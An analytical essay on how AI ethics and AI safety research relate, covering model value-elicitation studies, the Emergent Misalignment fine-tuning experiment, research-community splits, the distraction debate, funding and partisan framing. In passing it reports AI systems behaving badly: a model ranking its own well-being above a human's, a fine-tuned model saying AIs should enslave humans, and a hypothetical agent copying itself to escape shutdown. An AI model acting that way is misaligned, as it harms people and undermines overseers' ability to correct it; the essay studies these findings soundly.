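*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people, and *a* and *b* differ from group to group. The exchange rate between two groups is the point at which their curves give the same utility. On this measure, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. If somebody asks the same model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference.

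The technique that produced this finding about discrimination also produced findings about control. GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Reassuringly, more capable models generally disfavored outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though a few were exceptions. On American policy questions, the models clustered together, consistent with the left-leaning answers that Rozado and others have measured.

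The ten-to-one ratio is much less solid than it sounds, because modest changes in how a model answers produce large changes in the apparent exchange rate between lives. If two groups' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. A rate of 10 therefore requires a difference of about 2.3*a*. If that difference is halved, the rate falls to about 3.2.

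The answers change when the question is reworded. The researchers originally asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without stating that the people in the other option would die. When a critic reran the published code with both groups' fates stated, the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from about 6.2 to about 1.7. One of the original researchers replied that the test was meant to compare what two pieces of news imply about the world, and that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to one. This is a fair defense of the experiment, but it means dropping the alarming reading, since preferring one piece of news to another is very different from being willing to sacrifice ten Americans.

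The wider literature on models' values is similarly divided. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the results of survey-style tests often reflect the design of the test, and that a model's apparent preference on a narrow set of issues need not carry over to others. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which tested trade-offs specific to AI systems, found that coherent preferences were rare. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that preferences shift with the model's task, such as writing a school essay or a script for a video blog. By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) rephrased its tasks in five ways and found that models' decisions in concrete scenarios hardly changed, although their descriptions of their own values changed somewhat. But that study measured broad values and did not test choices between the lives of different groups.

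Newer models give a less tidy picture than the ranking from GPT-4o. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) put moral dilemmas to more than a dozen models and recorded how often each decided in favor of members of a group and how often against. The differences between those two rates, in percentage points, for three of the models were:

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Muslim | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
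| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.1 | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −8.2 | −2.4 | −15.8 | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −4.7 | −6.7 | −3.3 | +4.8 | −3.5 |

Each underlying rate has a margin of two to five points, so many of these differences could be noise, though DeepSeek's result for Hispanic people almost certainly isn't. All three models leaned toward Muslims, but white people did not come last in any of them. The test differs from the one in *Utility Engineering*, so the figures can't show whether developers fixed anything. They do suggest that people of almost any politics could object to some of the results.

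### Insecure code, bigotry and power

The best evidence for a deeper connection comes from an experiment seemingly unrelated to either subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user. None of the examples discussed women, minorities or the future of AI.

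The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. The modified model demeaned women when asked about gender roles, and described the mass slaughter of its opponents when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Elsewhere it wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

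The misaligned answers nearly disappeared with a second version of the training data, in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause them. One plausible reading is that the first version taught the model to write like an assistant who would secretly harm a user, and that such characters in the human writing it learned from also tend to be bigots and would-be tyrants.

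If that is right, a test for bigotry could give early warning of trouble with control, and companies would have a reason to test the same models for both. But this is uncertain, because the researchers measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with real power, and most of its answers were unremarkable. The bigotry was also the open kind that left and right both condemn. The experiment did not test whether the model would use a neutral-looking rule to mark down one group's job applications, so it provides no evidence about disparate impact, where the parties disagree most. And software can be badly biased without any of this behavior, as the hospital's score was.

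### How far apart the researchers are

Despite this common ground, researchers in the two fields mostly write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields. Among researchers with at least two such papers, 83.1% of ties between co-authors stayed within a field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

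The overall percentage can be higher than either field's because a tie between the fields lowers both fields' rates but counts only once in the total. Out of every 1,000 ties, the percentages imply about 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, nearly half of the ties would have been between the fields, so the separation is real and large.

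The idea of a schism may not fit most of the people involved, though. The three percentages fit together exactly if the count leaves out every tie that involves a researcher whom Roytburg and Miller label "mixed", meaning one who has used the vocabulary of both sides. Mixed researchers make up 51% of the 4,564 active researchers they analyzed, but a single stray keyword is enough for a researcher to be labeled mixed.

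Some of Roytburg and Miller's other evidence is weaker. They take the connection between the two fields to be fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration reflects the fact that a few people in AI have a great many co-authors. Better evidence of fragility is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

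Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: models that nobody can interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, changes in the data a system receives after training, and malicious use. The fields also share several remedies. For example, both try to teach systems human preferences, and both use autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to re-describe data in simpler terms. Ethics researchers use them to understand bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers use them to find concepts that a person can interpret.

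Ethics and safety researchers sometimes study the same topic for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold somebody accountable after a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. On other topics, the two fields hardly overlap. Safety papers rarely deal with reducing bias or involving affected people in the design of a system, and ethics papers rarely deal with self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, or monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The abstracts of safety papers have grown more like those of ethics papers over time, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

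### From shared methods to shared politics

Roytburg and Miller conclude that a truly safe system must be just, and that a just system must be robust and controllable. Under the broad definition of safety, the first claim is true by definition. Under the narrow one, the hospital's score is a counterexample to the first claim, and the fair agent that copies itself to escape shutdown is a counterexample to the second.

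It is tempting to go further and argue that people who worry about control belong politically with people who worry about discrimination, which in America would usually place them on the left. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Research on fairness and research on control deal with the same problem.
2. The same methods help with both.
3. People who need the same methods want the same things done with them.
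4. What they want is what the left wants.

The claim that fairness and control research address the same problem is about half true. The use of proxy measures explains some discrimination and some loss of control, but not the harm that a sexist employer or a terrorist intends. The two fields could still share methods even if their problems differ, much as engineers use the same X-ray machine to inspect welds and castings.

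The claim about methods is the best supported of the four, and the one with practical consequences. Researchers can use a tool that shows which concepts a network relies on to look for race or for deception. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model to resist attempts to trick it while treating groups fairly. An AI company that kept its fairness and safety teams apart out of political caution would pay for some of the same tools twice. But not every method transfers. Interviews with patients might help expose a biased score, but they would be unlikely to reveal an agent's concealed plan.

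The argument fails because people can share methods without sharing aims. Democrats and Republicans, for example, hire pollsters who draw their samples in the same way, but the parties have different platforms. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous researcher, used a method similar to the one in *Utility Engineering* to compare how models value lives by race, sex, nationality, religion and sexuality. The publication Pirate Wires presented the results as evidence of political bias, and reported that most models also valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. These figures have the same weaknesses as the original method. Safety researchers built the technique to study AI goals, and others used it to audit fairness on behalf of groups that the left seldom worries about.

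The last premise is true of only some remedies, since retraining the hospital's software to predict illness should offend neither party. No method settles what the hospital's program is for. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a manufacturer whose customers wanted, at least in part, to save money. How far to put sick patients ahead of savings is a political question, which a better audit makes harder to avoid. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields work on shared problems. They deliberately leave competing political philosophies aside and allow that some of the fields' goals may be incompatible.

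Even if shared methods don't create political allies, political differences are no reason for researchers to stop working together or sharing methods. A conservative who fears losing control of AI and a progressive who fears discrimination can inspect the same model with the same tool and publish the results together while still lobbying against each other's bills.

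## Whether attention to extinction risk takes attention from discrimination

Researchers who share a method may still compete for the same headlines, grants and invitations to hearings. Many people in AI ethics think they have been losing that competition since 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news. That June, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, called such talk "fearmongering" and asked for action on "actual risks".

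Some people who warned of extinction made the complaint easy to believe. Silva reports that an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

### What is supposed to run short

The distraction claim comes in at least four versions, which differ in what they take to be scarce:

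- People can worry about only so many things. A reader who has just learned that AI might kill everyone will care less about a biased hiring program.
- Foundations and governments set aside a limited sum for work on AI, and a dollar for research on control would otherwise have gone to research on fairness.
- A legislature passes few laws on any one technology. If its members spend a session on superintelligence, they will not get to discrimination.
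- Journalists and officials listen to a small circle of experts. If they turn to people who forecast catastrophe, some of whom run AI companies, then those people decide what counts as the problem.

Each version assumes that the supply of attention is limited, that extinction risk now takes a larger share of it, and that the increase came from discrimination's share. The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. An editor who makes room for a story about extinction may drop one about a new phone rather than one about biased software, or she may commission more stories about AI because the first did well.

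"Present harms" is also a much wider category than discrimination. A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the near-term security risks it wanted them to address were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. A government could follow that advice fully without ever checking whether hiring software discriminates.

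*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds the premise that money and policy attention are being wasted on rules that nobody can design until the dangerous machine exists. It calls for redirecting both to addressing bias, lost jobs and concentrated computing power. The Hugging Face hack has since weakened that premise, because regulators can now study agents that have acted outside their authority.

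### What frightening headlines did to readers

Researchers have tested the version about public worry most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples all came from the online panel Prolific and were balanced for ideology and gender.

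Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. One group of participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be if they occurred.

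The headlines about extinction did their work. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
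| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *P* is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

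Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than noise. The one decrease, which runs against the paper's title, came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps reading about extinction made harms such as biased hiring programs seem smaller by comparison. The third study did not reproduce the drop, and it was the better test because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. By a rough calculation from the published figures, its results are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not much more. It had no British participants, so the drop in the second study could still reflect a real effect in Britain.

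The experiments have limits that matter more for discrimination than for the general claim. "Immediate harms" included misinformation and job losses as well as bias, so a rise in concern about jobs could mask a fall in concern about bias. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the critics have in mind years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly says that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

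An informal survey of 82 people used a similar method, varying the order of the questions. Participants who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias, and they were somewhat more supportive of policies against it. Concern about AI safety correlated weakly with concern about bias (0.28). But if half the participants got each order, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Question order seldom has so large an effect, so the survey is weak evidence that concern about bias did not drop.

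### Searches and research papers

Online searches measure people's attention better than survey ratings do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on a comparison Grunewald made in late 2023 of Google searches before and after that spring's burst of extinction coverage. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher after the burst than between ChatGPT's launch and the burst, and searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher. Prominent critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

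But interest in everything about AI was rising, so Grunewald also estimated the effect of searches about extinction while holding general interest in AI constant. A rise of one standard deviation in these searches went with a rise of 0.2 in searches for "algorithmic bias", which could be due to chance. The same rise went with falls of 0.1 for "AI ethics" and 0.3 for copyright, which are small but harder to attribute to chance. The estimate assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a Senate hearing or a new chatbot could easily have done so. Grunewald called this evidence weak, and the data end a few months after the coverage they were meant to assess.

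Silva uses counts of research papers to argue that safety is overshadowing ethics. Among 69,290 papers from ten conferences, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7% while the total nearly tripled. Ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69.

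Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety research. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, including 53 from 2021, 145 from 2023, 154 from 2024 and 156 from 2025. Growth stalled just as the number of safety papers began to rise rapidly, which would be expected if safety research drew attention away from bias. But the collection is small, and some of the papers were found by following citations, which is likely to miss recent work. In Silva's much larger count, ethics papers kept a steady share while the conferences nearly doubled in size between 2023 and 2025, so the number of ethics papers must have risen by at least half.

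Silva's figures also cast doubt on whether extinction risk is what competes with discrimination for attention. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. A researcher who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may fear extinction, or may only want a product that works as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

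### Where the money went

The grants that critics worried about continued in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

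A larger sum followed in October 2025, when ten foundations, including Ford, pledged $500 million over five years to a program called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names democracy, education, culture, labor and security as the program's five priorities. Discrimination is not on the list by name, although the paragraph on security mentions automated decisions about credit and lending. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited nonprofits to apply for $10 million in grants for work on education, labor and the arts only.

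So a researcher who studies biased lending may find that a foundation's attention has shifted, but in this program it has shifted to teachers, workers and artists. Security has received funding too. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million over five years for risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, with an emphasis on near-term problems such as attacks on power grids and hospitals. These examples don't show what the foundations would have funded if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they do suggest that funders aren't simply choosing between extinction risk and discrimination.

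The best-documented loss to research on bias came from the Trump administration's grant cancellations, not from attention to extinction risk. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published a list of 3,483 National Science Foundation grants that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives". The administration began canceling grants the following spring, and slightly more than half of the canceled grants were on his list, according to Education Week (2025). One researcher who lost money was a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, The Daily Record's *‘I was shocked and saddened’* (2025) reported. In 2025 the administration ended or froze more than 3,800 grants from the foundation and the National Institutes of Health, leaving about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming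 extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

An overlap of half doesn't prove that officials worked from the senator's list, and the cuts hit much research unrelated to AI. But the hostility was to DEI, and officials could cancel a project on biased medical information without caring about extinction.

### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues test the claim about lawmakers against what politicians did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most powerful models. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

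The executive order is good evidence that officials had not forgotten discrimination. The California bills are much weaker evidence, because a law against deepfakes doesn't help a rejected job applicant. A list of topics also can't show how many officials worked on each one or how strictly anyone meant to enforce the rules.

The critics' clearest example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with extinction-related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers answered that countries could handle bias through their own laws and through international talks already under way. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit with climate summits, which give more time to warming than to local air pollution. This is a reasonable defense of one summit, but it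 would be less convincing if no domestic law followed.

They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they may accept this conclusion a little too easily. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Most of the paper's evidence is about present harms in general rather than discrimination in particular. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a company could spend its engineers' time removing bias and insults from training data, which on some theories of extinction risk would do nothing to make a future system controllable.

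### A quarrel about standing

Many people find it obvious that attention to extinction risk takes attention from discrimination, even though the evidence for this is thin. One explanation, common among people who worry about extinction, is that status is scarce, rather than attention.

According to this argument, the claim that attention to extinction risk takes attention from discrimination would be strange if taken literally. Nobody complains that reports of unsafe toys distract from unsafe car seats. The same consumer groups campaign on both, so a success on toys makes them more credible on car seats. In AI, different people lead the two causes, and they often dislike each other. Whenever a government takes extinction risk seriously, the people who predicted the danger look right, and their other beliefs gain credibility. Those who called the danger a fantasy look foolish, which hurts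 the campaign against discrimination because they are its best-known advocates. On this account, few people reason this way consciously.

The explanation fits the bitterness of the quarrel, which a dispute over press coverage would hardly produce. But it is somewhat unfair to the critics, who may have a simpler reason to call extinction risk a distraction, which is that they don't believe it is real. Someone who thinks that will consider any attention to it wasted, whoever gets the credit. Grunewald ended up close to this view and wrote that the two sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are, since agreement on that would end the argument about distraction.

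The point about status nearly restates the fourth version of the claim, so it doesn't refute that version either. Status determines who testifies and who drafts the rules. If officials believe one group's warnings and stop consulting the other, people who study discrimination have lost influence they could have used for their cause. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in most industries because they are rich and powerful, whether or not anyone talks about extinction. That explains why officials listen to chief executives, but not how they choose which professors to listen to.

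### What companies gain, and what an audit leaves alone

Critics who stress expertise usually also allege self-interest. They argue that a warning that a product might end the world appeals to investors because it implies that the product is extremely powerful. They add that such warnings draw regulators' attention away from systems already on sale and toward ones that do not exist yet. Gebru has called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who themselves invest heavily in AI companies.

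Swoboda and colleagues are skeptical. The success of ChatGPT is enough to explain why funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and a company that plays them up risks frightening voters into demanding strict rules at once. Companies can also argue that extinction risk is a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and dismissed futuristic speculation. An executive can use either argument to steer regulators away from whatever would cost his firm the most, so a company's benefiting from a claim is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

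In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) makes an objection that would apply even if discrimination got its full share of attention. Vice President Kamala Harris had just called in a speech for AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including harm to vulnerable groups. Many advocates were pleased, but Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought this was a trap, because presenting a cause as a safety issue changes what its supporters can ask for.

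Chen draws on a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and framed this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this implied that lawful violence was acceptable. The goal shifted from ending violence to modernizing the police, and as the prisons filled, reformers could argue only about whether officers had followed fair procedures. Chen expects something similar with AI. Once the question is whether a system is safe, campaigners can demand audits, evaluations and reports, but they will find it harder to ask whether a company should be collecting the data or watching its workers at all.

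Chen warns by analogy and offers no case in which an audit of an AI system replaced a larger reform. Audits also belong to AI ethics at least as much as to AI safety. In Silva's count, 4.9% of ethics papers used audits as evidence, compared with 0.4% of safety papers. It took outsiders with access to a hospital's records to find that its software was passing over sick Black patients, and their remedy was more useful to those patients than a general critique of data collection would have been. Chen's argument will appeal mainly to readers who already want to restrain the companies' business model. A conservative might think an audit that fixes the fault and leaves the company alone is the right outcome.

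A more modest version of the worry has better evidence. Developers train models to avoid toxic language and use classifiers to catch hate speech, both of which count as safety in the broad sense. Silva lists papers from 2020 to 2025 which found that these measures harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as a finding about ethics rather than safety. A safety team that doesn't follow the ethics literature could therefore make a model worse for Black users without noticing, even if the team takes no money from other work.

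### Whether the quarrel has hurt AI safety

Attention to discrimination could also take attention from extinction risk. There is even less evidence on this, partly because the people who study distraction have mostly looked at whether extinction risk draws attention from discrimination.

Attention does not seem to have suffered. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold during the years of the quarrel. In the survey of 82 people, those who answered questions about bias first were no less concerned about safety afterwards. Participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, including those who had read no headlines, did rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but that may simply be their opinion of the odds. Searches about extinction fell back after the spring of 2023 while searches about algorithmic bias rose, which looks like the usual fading of interest in a news story.

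Arguments about present harms have given politicians a respectable reason to oppose rules on catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, he said that it focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized ones. He also said that it might burden the state's AI companies and slow innovation, and nobody outside his office can tell which reason counted for more. The open hostility may also have done harm, since research on science communication suggests that audiences forgive experts for admitting what they don't know but trust both sides less when experts fight publicly.

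Being associated with DEI could harm a research field more than competing with fairness research for attention, and it can happen to fields that don't compete with it at all. ProPublica journalists went through Cruz's list and found that many of the grants had nothing to do with DEI. Research on plant biodiversity seemed to be listed because the proposal contained the word "diversity". A proposal to study deceptive AI agents that also promised to test them for racial bias would have run the same risk.

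## How AI risk comes to be seen as a left-wing concern

The word "safety" can give AI risk a left-wing reputation, just as the word "diversity" seems to have put plant research on Senator Cruz's list. People may also come to see AI risk as left-wing because the remedies resemble things the left already wants, its advocates share staff and donors with left-wing groups, party leaders give them that impression, or opponents deliberately label it that way.

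### The word "safety"

Developers train chatbots and image generators on huge amounts of internet material, including a lot of bigotry and falsehood. Retraining the models would have taken months and cost a lot. As Axios explained in 2024, companies in a hurry to sell their products instead added "guardrails", which are patchy fixes to a finished model's output. Developers used one such fix to stop image generators from drawing every professional as white.

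Google went too far in trying to make its Gemini model's images diverse. In 2024 the model drew America's founding fathers as people of color and Nazi soldiers as racially diverse. Many conservatives took such images as proof that the big companies' AI was "woke" and untrustworthy.

Companies describe such filters as safety measures, so a conservative annoyed by the pictures had a reason to distrust the next person who asked for more AI safety, even though the mistake had nothing to do with whether people can control a powerful machine. Axios credits Elon Musk with leading an effort to redefine "AI safety" to mean removing limits on what AI may say. He had a commercial interest, since his company xAI was taking that approach with its own products. Musk also shows that a person can dislike the filters and still fear extinction. He warned for years that AI threatened humanity, and he helped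 create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the danger, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

The confusion continued after the pictures were gone. *The Machine That Decides What You Know*, by Malone and Malone, begins with donors who fear extinction and goes on to warn that people who write rules for AI may help decide "what the machine is allowed to tell you". But a law requiring companies to test whether their agents can escape would not change the opinions a chatbot expresses.

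### What right-leaning outlets reported

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the best study of how American news outlets of different politics cover AI. It uses English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, found by searching a news database for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". GPT-4o picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarized each harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own sorting of 300 harms, with an average F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect, and both misses and false alarms lower the score).

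The American part covers 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, or 7,983 by the count in the paper's tables. Ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check supplied each outlet's politics. An article counts toward every category it mentions, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
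| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The second row looks like the reverse of what one would expect if discrimination were a left-wing subject. The definition of the category explains most of this. It includes unfair treatment and misrepresentation of any group, software that works worse for some groups than others, and "toxic content", which ranges from hate speech and child sexual abuse material to profanity and inflammatory political speech. The definition does not require the victims to belong to a minority.

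Right-leaning outlets complained that Gemini had falsified the founding fathers, that ChatGPT's training made it unfair to conservatives, and that moderation software flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about a heavily pregnant woman, eight months along, whom police arrested because face recognition had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. GPT-4o put all of these in the same category. Conservative journalists had their own discrimination complaints, much like Rozado's complaint that chatbots lean left, so the 36.1% doesn't show that they had taken up the concerns of AI ethics.

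The choice of outlets probably matters too. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, and five websites, not including Fox News, account for 430 of those. One of the five, NewsBusters, exists to catalog liberal bias in the media and supplied 116 articles. If about 80 of them fell into the discrimination category, which is a guess, that category's share of the other right-leaning articles would be 25%, the same as on the left. The statistical test shows that the groups of outlets differ by more than chance, but it treats every article as independent evidence, and articles from one small website tend to resemble each other.

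In examples given by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets covering the safety and failures of AI systems wrote about humanity losing control of its civilization or dying out, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots that were unreliable and easy to trick. These are illustrations that they did not count, so the examples can't show that extinction was a right-wing story, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it was already a left-wing one in October 2024.

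*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers 42,853 English-language articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. Societal risks received the most coverage, and existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Differences between left-wing and right-wing outlets were largest in Europe, while North American coverage followed the worldwide pattern. These findings only weakly confirm the American result because both studies used the same database, months and ratings. The 27-country study also excluded outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as questionable or conspiratorial, which probably removed some of the most partisan coverage.

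*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) is a discourse analysis of how Fox News has talked about AI risk since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Hansen interpreted the language of the coverage instead of only counting topics, and found three main themes: AI as a Chinese threat to the nation, AI as ideological overreach by "the Left", and AI risk as something for individuals to handle. Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. Hansen also says the analysis has a normative aim, and a reader with other politics might have sorted the same broadcasts differently. But the second theme agrees with what Allaham and colleagues found on conservative websites.

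Together, the studies suggest that conservative audiences heard a lot about the dangers of AI, and that the left was often presented as the danger. This is different from hearing that only the left worries about AI, but it could still hurt AI safety advocates, because anyone who asks for public control over AI may look to these audiences like the people they were warned about.

### Remedies that resemble the left's

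Many American conservatives distrust regulation of business, so a demand for rules on AI companies can sound left-wing before anyone has heard the reason for it. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reported that in September 2026 Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called for strict rules that would hold AI companies accountable for harm they had already done "while also preventing future harm". Greer's position is consistent, since the same companies cause both kinds of harm. But the demand bundles the two causes, so a conservative who fears only the future harm can't support it without also supporting accountability for past harm.

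Regulating AI is not always a left-wing cause, though. On July 23, 2026, two days after the Hugging Face hack was disclosed, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. On the same day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill on advanced AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that some of the conservatives keenest on AI, and some of those most suspicious of it, even want the government to take stakes in AI firms.

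Data centers have a similar mix of opponents. Environmental groups object to them, and so do some members of Make America Healthy Again, a movement allied with President Trump. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, found right-wing commentators divided. Some suggested that China was behind the protests, while others admitted that much of the opposition was local and genuine.

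### People and donors

Irreplaceable, a group that wants AI development paused and put under public control, began its campaign on August 28, 2026. Veterans of two climate organizations, the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, helped launch it, so a conservative who looked into the group would find real ties to climate activism. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that one of the group's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. Protos, which often covers cryptocurrency, presented the group's $2,000 a week for organizers as a reason to doubt that it was a grassroots movement.

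The Center for AI Safety also has ties to an attempt to reach the right. The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, accused it of building a fake grassroots organization called Humans First to "infiltrate the right". The Dossier reported that NBC News then confirmed that the center's staff had founded Humans First and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

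Even if the newsletter describes the payments accurately, they don't show that the donors are "far-left". Coefficient Giving belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose main causes, according to The Standard, are global poverty, factory farming and catastrophic risk. Racial and sexual discrimination are not among them. Many AI ethics researchers, who tend to be on the left, have long been at odds with the movement. An organization with ties to both Humans First and Irreplaceable appears to be looking for supporters wherever it can find them. This is ordinary lobbying, though the conservatives it lobbies may reasonably want to know who is paying.

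The people who spread The Dossier's story had interests of their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post viewed more than 21 million times. Musk, who owns an AI company, shared the story. The Dossier also claims the support of Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, funds campaigns against AI regulation. The newsletter depends on subscriptions and asked for them in the same article.

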